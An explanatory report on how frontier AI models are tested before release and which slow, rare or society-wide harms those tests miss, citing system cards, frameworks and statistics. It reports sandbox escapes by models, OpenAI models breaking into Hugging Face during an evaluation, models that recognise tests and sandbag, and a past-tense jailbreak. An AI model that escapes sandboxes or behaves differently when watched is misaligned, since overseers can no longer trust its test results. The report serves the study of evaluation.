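# Harms that tests before release miss in frontier AI systems

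## What is tested before a frontier AI model is released?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability any developer has reached. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models and release new ones every few months. The developer tests each model before releasing it. This is usually called pre-deployment evaluation, a term that covers any test of an AI model or product before outside users get it.

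The tests that most influence the decision to release a model check for a few severe dangers, such as whether someone could use it to make a biological weapon or break into a company's network, and whether it acts against its instructions. Many of the other harms people fear from AI would develop over months or years after release. These include job losses, markets dominated by a few firms, errors shared by thousands of systems, and gradual changes in people who use a chatbot every day. Most of them can arise only once a large number of people use the technology. Whether a test before release could detect them depends first on how current tests work.

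### The kinds of test

A capability evaluation measures the best performance testers can get from a model. Anthropic, for instance, tested how many of 1,829 software vulnerabilities already published by others its model Claude Mythos 5.2 could rediscover. The model found 89.6% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

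A propensity evaluation measures how a model tends to behave when it is free to behave otherwise. Anthropic put the same model, Mythos 5.2, through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Most of the tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used login credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for its predecessor, Mythos 5.1. A model able to escape every time could still score zero on such a test, so a propensity evaluation cannot replace a test of what the model is able to do, or the reverse.

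In red teaming, specialists or other AI models search for failures by attacking a model with hostile or misleading inputs. An input that gets past the model's safeguards is called a jailbreak. An uplift study measures how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. In the cleanest design, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare the results.

Anthropic ran an exercise similar to an uplift study on Mythos 5.2. Participants had 16 hours to complete a research task with the model's help, on either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. According to results quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 27 of the 32 participants thought the task impossible in that time without the model, and graders estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken 15 working days. But no report scored above 3 out of 10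 for feasibility. The time saved was also estimated by participants and graders, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with a group that worked without the model.

Developers publish two kinds of document that connect tests to decisions. A safety framework sets the rules for which dangers the developer tests for and which results trigger which safeguards. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, covers only catastrophic risks. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. A system card is a report published with a model that describes the tests and their results.

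### One system card, from test to decision

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) is more than 200 pages long. (Anthropic has since published newer cards, for Claude Opus 5.5 later that month and for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.) Fable and Mythos are the same model and differ only in their safeguards. Apart from tests of general ability and the model's welfare, the tests fell into six groups.

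| Danger | How Anthropic tested for it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Exercises run by people; automated tasks, such as the design of RNA sequences | Meaningful help with known weapons, but no replacement for the rare experts whom a new weapon would require |
| Automation of AI research | Comparison with the company's own researchers; measures of how far the model speeds up their work | Well below human researchers; risk low |
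| Cyberattacks | Four sets of tasks in finding and exploiting software flaws | The strongest cyber capabilities of any model Anthropic had released |
| Harmful requests and users' wellbeing | Single requests and longer conversations, on subjects including suicide, eating disorders, child safety and elections | Mixed: somewhat more undesirable answers to single harmful requests than recent models gave |
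| Misuse of the model as an agent | Malicious coding and computer tasks; simulated influence campaigns; hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads | Anthropic's best result so far against hidden instructions on one outside benchmark; no clear result on influence campaigns |
| The model's own conduct | Automated audit of behaviour; monitoring of use inside the company; analysis of the model's internal workings | Slightly worse than Opus 5, better than Mythos 5; risk of catastrophic harm "low", no longer "very low" |

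Anthropic's own staff ran most of these tests. Outside evaluators tested versions of the model with and without its safety training. One of them, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, reached findings on AI research that agreed with Anthropic's. Another outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it, and Anthropic rates the incident as low in severity.

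Two of the results shaped the release. Anthropic's framework has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1, at which a model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to make a known weapon, and CB-2, at which it could replace the scarce experts needed to make a new one. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had passed the first threshold but not the second. It therefore gave the public Fable, which blocks certain requests in biology and cybersecurity, and limited Mythos to vetted people and organisations. Because the model's cyber skills had grown, Anthropic also chose a wider safety margin for the classifiers, the programs that screen requests, and accepted that they would block some harmless work.

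Other results required more judgement. In the simulated influence campaigns, a version of the model without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because models already score near the top of that test and its targets are simulated people. thezvi complains that, although scores on the biology tests in the November card rise with each model, Anthropic has not made clear what score would have crossed the next threshold. He still agrees that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it.

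A model that crosses a capability threshold is usually still released. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, assesses capabilities in three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI rates the larger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, "Critical" in cybersecurity and "High" in the other two, according to passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI released the model with what it describes as its strongest safeguards yet.

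These tests are good at detecting a jump in a dangerous skill. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from the summer, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, with a median time of about 15 hours and a median cost of $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI tested versions without the public safeguards and considers the result a minimum estimate of the model's ability. Because of this result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

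*AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the US government's request, so that its capabilities could be assessed before the public release on July 9.

Hacking is unusually well suited to a short test because one model is enough to do the damage, an attempt succeeds or fails within hours, and the testers know in advance what counts as success.

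### How much time and access outside testers get

Outside testers matter because a company that tests its own product has a reason to interpret the results favorably. But outside testers depend on the same company for access. Some told Axios in July 2026 (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they now get far less time with a model before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Testers often share a single connection to the model and reach its usage limits before they can run a large or thorough evaluation.

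SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates models' abilities in biology, disclosed that it had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test Astra and reduced the scope of its assessment to fit, but then received only four. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* notes that independent evaluations often need 20 business days or more, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions under which evaluators work. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

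The shortage arises because developers give testers access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that testers therefore "have to stay on their good side". The EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluation of large developers' models but does not require it. In September Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access like that of employees, although Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic that involves promoting Anthropic's AI tools to firms. thezvi's *AI #197* notes that OpenAI has since announced some form of embedded evaluators.

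Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing company Apollo Research, doubts that release is the right moment to test. He thinks a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, could do harm during training or internal tests, so he proposes testing earlier. He cites a case from July, when OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety evaluation. Slow harms, by contrast, may appear only after release, since even the 20 business days of AEF-1 are only four weeks.

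### The evaluation gap

More time for testing would not make the results fully trustworthy. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term "evaluation gap" to mean that a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in the world. The report gives several reasons. Many tests are out of date or cover a narrow range of tasks, and test questions end up in models' training data. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use and at exploiting loopholes in tests.

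Later events support these reasons. The AISI network took months to build and no longer distinguishes between OpenAI's newest models. Replacements are expensive. One testing company told Axios that a harder cyber benchmark would require it to buy unpublished vulnerabilities at $50,000 to $100,000 each. To guard against leaked answers, OpenAI based one biology test on 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public. It asked the model to estimate how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*).

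Nobody has a comparable remedy for models that recognise a test. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Their low rate of sandbox escapes may therefore not carry over to real use. Capability results are less affected, because a model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, whether or not it believed the network was real. A model that fails may lack the ability or may have held back.

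Evaluators disagree on how informative the results are. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to learn much beyond the specific settings of a test. He also thinks the tests have produced fairly strong evidence that current systems do not cheat at tasks to advance some long-term goal.

### Three layers at which safety can be evaluated

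The evaluation gap concerns how well a test measures its target, which is a separate question from which target to choose. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides the possible targets into three layers. The first is capability, where evaluators study the AI system and its outputs in isolation. The second is human interaction, which covers who uses the system, for what purpose, and what happens to them. The third is systemic impact, the effect on society, the economy and the natural environment.

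A capability test can measure, for example, how often a model produces false information. Finding out whether anyone believes it requires a study of people, because belief depends on the reader and on how an application presents the text. Studies of individual readers cannot establish whether public trust in the news declines, because that also depends on social norms and on institutions such as fact-checkers. Weidinger and colleagues add that some harms have effects too small to detect in any one user and become noticeable only across a whole population.

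Evaluators can work on all three layers at once. When the researchers collected the existing safety evaluations in October 2023, they found few at the second or third layer. Developers have since done some evaluations at the second layer, often with simulated people instead of real ones. Examples include the influence campaigns in Anthropic's card and a mental-health benchmark with simulated users in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The closest thing to a third-layer evaluation in Anthropic's card is the measurement of how much the model speeds up AI research, which covers only Anthropic itself.

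Weidinger and colleagues accept that a system's direct effects on society may remain unknown until after release, though forecasts and experience with comparable technologies can give a first indication. Improving today's tests would not change that. Even if outside testers had all the time and access they wanted, no model could recognise a test, and every result held true in ordinary use, a developer would know only what one model does for one person, or one attacker, over the length of a test. It would still not know what happens to a profession once most of its employers have bought the same system, or to a user in the second year of daily conversation.

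## Why can a model pass its tests and still cause harm later?

A test result describes what one version of a model did on certain tasks, under certain conditions, over a certain time. A developer who releases the model because of that result assumes it will hold for other tasks, under other conditions and over a longer time. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out the steps behind that assumption. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause serious harm, design a simpler task to stand in for each one, and try to get the model to do it. If the model fails, they infer that it is probably safe to release. The inference holds only if the list of dangers is complete, any model that could cause one of the harms could also do the stand-in task, and the evaluators got the model's best performance.

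Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart wrote *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI. They argue that a test can prove a model has an ability but can't rule it out, because a model that fails may succeed once someone finds a better way of using it. For example, GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type in a published software security benchmark. When other researchers gave it better supporting software, it exploited 71% at the first attempt.

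Barnett and Thiergart think tests can rule out some kinds of misuse, provided the evaluators are better than any attacker at getting dangerous work out of the model. They also think tests can give early warning of which jobs AI might automate. But they focus mainly on what a model can do, and many feared harms from AI require no hidden ability. A chatbot may do exactly what its developer tested it for and still harm people because of how often, how long or how widely they use it.

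### Three ways to miss a harm

Tests miss some harms, called out-of-scope harms, because nobody looked for them, even though a suitable test might be short and cheap. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the International AI Safety Report, describe a study of language models that researchers had trained further to sound warm. The warm models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models. A developer could also test for these errors before release, but someone has to think of them first. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

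Other harms are too rare or too slow to show up in the test. Evaluators may look for the right harm and still miss it because it happens once in a million conversations or begins after six months. A larger or longer test could find it.

Harms of wide use arise only when many people, firms or systems use AI at once. A test of one model or one user cannot reveal them, however large or long it is, because it does not include that wide use. To detect them, researchers have to study a group, a market or a whole profession. Rare or slow harms and harms of wide use are both structurally missed harms, meaning that even a well-run test misses them.

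One harm can escape for several reasons. If long use of a chatbot made people lonelier, a developer might miss it because no rule required a test for loneliness. Adding a two-week test would bring the harm into scope, and the test would probably still miss it. (A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it is a different problem, a fault in measuring harms that evaluators are already looking for.)

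### Sample size

Suppose testers hold *n* conversations with a model and none of them goes wrong. How high could the true failure rate still be? If each conversation fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take as the upper limit the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

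Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three, which medical researchers use when no patient in a drug trial has suffered a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends using it instead of concluding that the drug is safe.

After 10,000 clean test conversations, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. On a service where 1.2 billion people each have one conversation a week, that rate would produce 360,000 failures a week. The true number might be far lower, or zero, but testers can't tell from these results. To lower the limit to one failure a week, they would need 3.6 billion clean conversations, which is three weeks of the service's traffic. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt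 Stress Testing* (2026) notes that multiplying a failure rate by the number of uses is only a first approximation, because real conversations are not fully independent and hostile users adapt.

For common failures, much smaller tests are enough. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), Bandana Kaur of the research lab at APIsec, a security vendor, calculates the chance that a model with a given failure rate will pass a test without a single failure. The smallest test in the table below is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and 2,100 prompts is the size of the largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined.

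| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

AdvBench will almost certainly catch a model that fails once in 100 prompts and almost certainly miss one that fails once in 10,000. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless and wants developers who report no failures to also publish the upper limit on the failure rate.

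The formula also makes real tests look more informative than they are, because it treats every prompt as independent. Benchmarks often contain many prompts written from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the rest. In one of Kaur's examples, prompts come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. In that case, 10,000 prompts carry about as much information as 2,900 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.03% to about 0.1%.

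Test prompts may also differ from what people type. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This difference is partly intentional, since the benchmarks imitate attackers and the queries came from ordinary use. But unless there is some reason to think test prompts represent real ones, a test that finds no failures sets no upper limit on failures in real use.

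Testers can make each attempt more informative instead of adding more attempts. Kaur gives a hypothetical example of a red-teaming campaign that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. An unsuccessful campaign would then provide as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts without a failure would in testing whether a model fails once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. To measure the real percentages, a developer would have to try the campaign on a model known to be dangerous and publish how often it worked. Kaur finds that almost no developers do this.

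### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Testers may not need to see a rare failure to estimate how often it happens. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, start from the fact that a model's answers to the same prompt vary. A prompt that usually draws a refusal might draw a harmful answer once in 500 attempts. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it by collecting many answers to the prompt, or calculate the chance of one specific answer from the model's own probabilities. The result measures how close the model came to failing on that prompt, even if it never failed in the test.

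Most of the danger comes from the few prompts most likely to produce a harmful response. With 1,000 test prompts, researchers can measure how the probability of such a response rises from the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts to the riskiest 1 in 1,000, and extend the trend to the riskiest 1 in 100,000. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls almost linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to prompts too rare to appear in the test.

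The researchers tested the method on prompts asking how to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast results for 90,000, the estimate for the riskiest prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. This fell to 72% across a wider range of test sizes and models. The method underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous error, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

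The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same mix as the prompts people will send after release, and that the straight line continues. Jones and colleagues checked the method only for deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test, but 1.2 billion conversations a week is 120,000 times the size of a 10,000-conversation test. They expect the method to extend to larger deployments, but checking this would take millions or billions of prompts.

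Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the assumptions can fail on real prompts. Using chatbot users' prompts that had been marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. One explanation is that users send rare kinds of prompt that don't appear in a small test. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about 100. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their worst failures are easier to forecast. This cut the forecasts' squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, a game in which a model guards a password and a simulated maze with traps. The largest language models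 they trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a different method to estimate how often a model would give harmful answers to a given prompt. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version that gives such answers more often, then weight that version's answers to estimate the original's rate. This requires fewer answers for each prompt, but it does not help predict which prompts people will send.

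These methods can estimate some failures that an ordinary test would miss, but only failures that someone has already defined and can recognise in a single answer. They cannot estimate changes in a job market, or in a user over a year.

### Duration

A test with many users can still be too short to reveal a harm that takes months to appear. If 10,000 people use a chatbot for one week each, their use adds up to about 192 years, but nobody has used it for more than seven days. The test will miss any harm that begins in the sixth month of use. This is why *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking, when a trial finds no side effects, how many patients it had and how long researchers followed them.

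When a harm grows gradually, a larger test can partly replace a longer one. Suppose that relying on a chatbot weakens some skill by the same amount each month. The effect after one month would be one-twelfth of the effect after a year. Detecting it would take 144 times as many participants, because the number needed rises with the inverse square of the effect's size. If 200 people would be enough for a year-long study, the one-month test would need 28,800. Even if that test detected the decline, researchers would not know whether it would continue, level off or reverse as people grew used to the chatbot.

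Developers release new models every few months, so by the time a year-long study ends, most users may have moved to a successor. The results remain useful if the harm comes from something both models share, such as a tendency to agree with the user. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, call for more long-term studies because risks from sustained, personalised use can develop in unexpected ways.

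### Unit of study

Most tests examine one model, and tests that involve people usually measure the effect on each person separately. But one person's use of AI often affects other people, and measuring each person separately can miss those effects. Statisticians use the term "interference" when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome.

If 100 equally qualified people apply for 10 jobs without AI, each has a 10% chance of being hired. In a hypothetical trial, researchers give 10 of them, chosen at random, an AI aid that improves their applications, and 3 of the 10 are hired. The other 90 applicants get the remaining 7 jobs, a success rate of just under 8%. The trial appears to show that the aid raises a person's chance of getting a job by about 22 percentage points.

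If all 100 applicants use the aid, there are still only 10 jobs, so each person's chance is 10% again. The trial was a sound measure of what happens when a few people have the aid, but it didn't measure what happens when the aid is released and everybody has it. Part of the apparent benefit also came from a drop in the chances of people without the aid, from 10% to just under 8%.

A bigger trial of the same design would not correct this. With 100,000 applicants, 10,000 jobs and 10,000 people using the aid, researchers would get the same misleading answer with a smaller margin of error. They would need to compare whole groups, for example towns where everyone has the aid with towns where nobody does. Interference can also make a trial underestimate a benefit, as happens when vaccinating some people also protects the unvaccinated neighbours they are compared with.

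Wide use of a model can cause harm even when its users don't compete with each other. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small number of models now support applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, so a fault in one model can spread to all these fields. A test can measure how often a model makes a given mistake, but that rate doesn't reflect how many hospitals rely on the model. If a thousand do, the same mistake can reach all of them at once.

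### Fixed setting

Testers have to choose which version of a model to test, which tools and prompts to give it, and what kind of user to test it with. After release, other people change all of these. GPT-4 Turbo's improvement at hacking, from 5% to 71%, came entirely from new software around the model. People also phrase requests in ways testers did not expect. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get past a model's safety training. They also cite a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

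Developers can make tests more realistic, for instance by building them from conversations with an earlier model. But more realistic prompts cannot reproduce how institutions respond to a release. An employer may reorganise its departments around a model, and a school may change its exams because pupils have one, but neither will do so for a two-week trial. Conversations with an earlier model are also a poor guide to uses that only the new one makes possible.

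### No comparison group

Researchers can keep measuring after release to find changes that a short test misses, but they may not be able to tell whether the model caused them. To do that, they need to know what would have happened without the model. They usually estimate this by comparing people who have the model with similar people who do not, which is no longer possible once everyone uses it.

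Suppose that students' writing gets worse in the two years after a chatbot's release. To find out whether the chatbot caused the decline, researchers could compare the students with those of earlier years, but schools, exams and phones will also have changed. They could compare users with the few students who refuse to use the chatbot, but those students probably differed from the others to begin with. The chatbot may also affect the students who refuse it, because they share classrooms with its users and their teachers have adapted to it.

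A trial before release can have a good comparison group, but it is short. Researchers can study the model for longer after release, but they may no longer have a suitable comparison group. In a staged release, groups get access at different dates, so the people still waiting serve as a comparison until the last group joins. This works less well when the people waiting already feel the effects, as the applicants without the aid did.

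The table matches each limit with the kind of harm it can hide.

| Limit | Kind of harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody looks for the harm | Out-of-scope harm | A chatbot trained to sound warm endorses conspiracy theories more often |
| Sample size | Rare harm | A dangerous answer occurs once in a million conversations |
| Duration | Slow harm | A user's skill declines after months of relying on a chatbot |
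| Unit of study | Harm of wide use | An aid helps one applicant get a job, but the number of jobs stays the same when everyone has it |
| Fixed setting | Out-of-scope harm, rare harm or harm of wide use | Employers reorganise work around a model in ways no trial included |
| No comparison group | Slow harm or harm of wide use | Students' writing gets worse, and no similar group without the chatbot remains |

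## Which harms do company frameworks and laws leave out of testing?

Part of the gap in testing is deliberate, because companies and legislators have decided which dangers tests must cover and have left out most slow or widespread harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its safety framework, gives the clearest account of such a decision. OpenAI focuses most on the three categories in its system cards (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement), which it calls Tracked Categories. It tests for these capabilities at every release the framework covers and prepares safeguards in case a model crosses a threshold.

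### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI makes a capability a Tracked Category only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company does not apply these criteria to job displacement or market concentration in its framework, but a plain reading of the wording would give these results:

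| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Job displacement | Market concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from a frontier AI capability to severe harm | Met: employers could use models in place of staff | Probably met: a few developers could come to supply most of the economy |
| Measurable | Capability evaluations that closely track the potential for harm | Not met | Not met |
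| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Depends on whose losses count | Depends on whose losses count |
| Net new | An outcome impossible at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021 | Arguable | Doubtful |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody can feasibly remedy | Not met if it is gradual | Not met while regulators can act |

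Both harms fail OpenAI's measurability criterion because it requires a capability test. Testers can measure whether a model prepares tax returns as well as an accountant, but the number of accountants who lose their jobs also depends on prices, demand for tax advice and employers' decisions. A developer's market share depends on its rivals and contracts, which a test of its model doesn't cover.

Severity is less clear, because OpenAI does not specify whether economic damage means the losses of those who are harmed or the loss that remains after subtracting other people's gains. If two million workers each lost $50,000 a year in pay, their losses would reach $200 billion in two years, which is within OpenAI's range. But employers and their customers would keep some of that money through lower costs and prices, so the loss to the whole economy could be far smaller. Similarly, if a few dominant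 suppliers overcharged by 5% on $4 trillion of annual sales, buyers would lose $200 billion a year, but the suppliers would gain most of it.

OpenAI decides whether a harm is net new partly by asking whether the same "threat actor" could have caused it without frontier AI. That term fits a terrorist or a hacker better than an employer who lawfully replaces staff. Machines displaced workers and companies built monopolies long before 2021, so either harm could count as net new only because of its speed or scale.

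The last criterion excludes gradual harms almost by definition. A million job losses spread over five years do not happen all at once, and governments have remedies, including unemployment benefits and retraining. Competition authorities can fine a dominant company or break it up. Someone could argue that these remedies don't work and the harm is therefore irremediable, but evidence for this is hard to get in advance.

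A risk must meet all five criteria, so failing the measurement criterion alone would exclude both harms. Dropping that criterion would require OpenAI to look for job losses, but it would not give the company a test that could find them. The severity criterion also excludes harms that a short test could find. For example, testers can already measure how often a chatbot gives unsafe medical advice, but a typical error of this kind would not injure thousands of people. OpenAI says its wider safety work covers many harms below the framework's level of severity, and its system cards include some tests for them. However, poor results on those tests do not cross any threshold in the framework.

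Two other parts of the framework suggest that OpenAI had more freedom than the criteria imply. One is a list of Research Categories, for capabilities that do not meet the criteria but could contribute to severe harm. The five entries include a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, and sandbagging, which means performing differently in a safety test than in real conditions. For every entry, OpenAI commits to working out how the harm could happen, developing ways to measure it and publishing summaries of its findings where feasible. A risk can therefore be on this list before anyone has a good test for it, but job displacement and market concentration are not on it.

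The other is AI self-improvement. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The threshold measures how much skilled labour a model can supply inside one company. OpenAI tracks self-improvement because faster research could outpace its ability to control new models, and it describes the possible consequences as hard to predict. Because OpenAI tracks this capability without being able to specify the eventual harm, its exclusion of economic harms seems partly a judgement about priorities.

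### Why OpenAI removed persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) included persuasion as a category. When OpenAI removed it in version 2, it argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, citing its support for state laws on tracing the origin of AI-generated content as an example. It also noted that the framework is for severe harms and concluded that persuasion did not fit the criteria, without going through them one by one.

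OpenAI now handles persuasion by banning the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigating influence operations, and setting rules for its models' behaviour in a public document called the Model Spec. In October 2026 it reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including human agency, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The company acknowledged that its models did not yet fully reflect the new version. These measures may well reduce manipulation, but none sets a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would hold back a model.

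Manipulation has since returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework lists manipulation as one of four categories of risk, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For the other three, OpenAI has defined tiers of capability and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. For manipulation, it has no tiers and calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release may address influence operations better than evaluating a model beforehand.

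This argument has some merit, since an influence campaign depends on its audience and on how many accounts spread it. But other companies have tried to test for the risk before release. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own. DeepMind's threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Anthropic also tests for manipulation before release, although its simulated influence campaigns were inconclusive.

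### Whether the framework has changed since August 2026

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. In its August 18 announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised more modestly to "evolve" the framework. The changes it described were closer monitoring of models during training, stronger evidence that they behave as intended, and tighter security around the computers on which it trains them. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026.

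OpenAI was still applying version 2 of its framework on September 1, when *Path to Astra* (2026) judged the company's new model against the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold as worded in April 2025. Later that month, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers write a safety case, a structured argument about risk, before continuing any major run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. It was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". By November 18, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and another before public release.

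These changes move safety checks earlier in a model's development, which partly addresses Marius Hobbhahn's complaint that release is too late to begin them. They do not add economic or social harms to the list of dangers, and neither does OpenAI's November 30 proposal for standards shared by all frontier developers, as described in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. The proposal would require developers to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI favours setting these thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and wants the first one to focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

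### Why other companies' frameworks leave out the same harms

Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 has no threshold for job losses or market concentration, and Anthropic's covers only catastrophic risks. The companies treat manipulation differently, but their frameworks work in much the same way. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares several developers' policies, reports that developers share commitments to halt their plans if a dangerous capability emerges before they have safeguards for it, and to test models in ways that do not underestimate their capabilities.

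Both commitments depend on a capability, which a developer can look for in a single model. A framework of this type would give a developer no rule for acting on a forecast of unemployment or market shares, even a reliable one.

### What the law requires companies to look for

The EU defines the relevant risks much more broadly than the companies do. Under its AI Act, a systemic risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that rely on a model. Large job losses or the dominance of a few suppliers could meet this definition. A developer might argue that such effects come from wide adoption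 and are not specific to the most advanced models.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign as a way to show they comply with the Act, turns the definition into two tasks. Signatories must always assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also search for others by listing possible risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, examining features such as how fast each risk would develop and whether anyone could reverse it, and deciding which are systemic. The Code lists risks to economic security and risks from concentration of power among the examples of what they might find.

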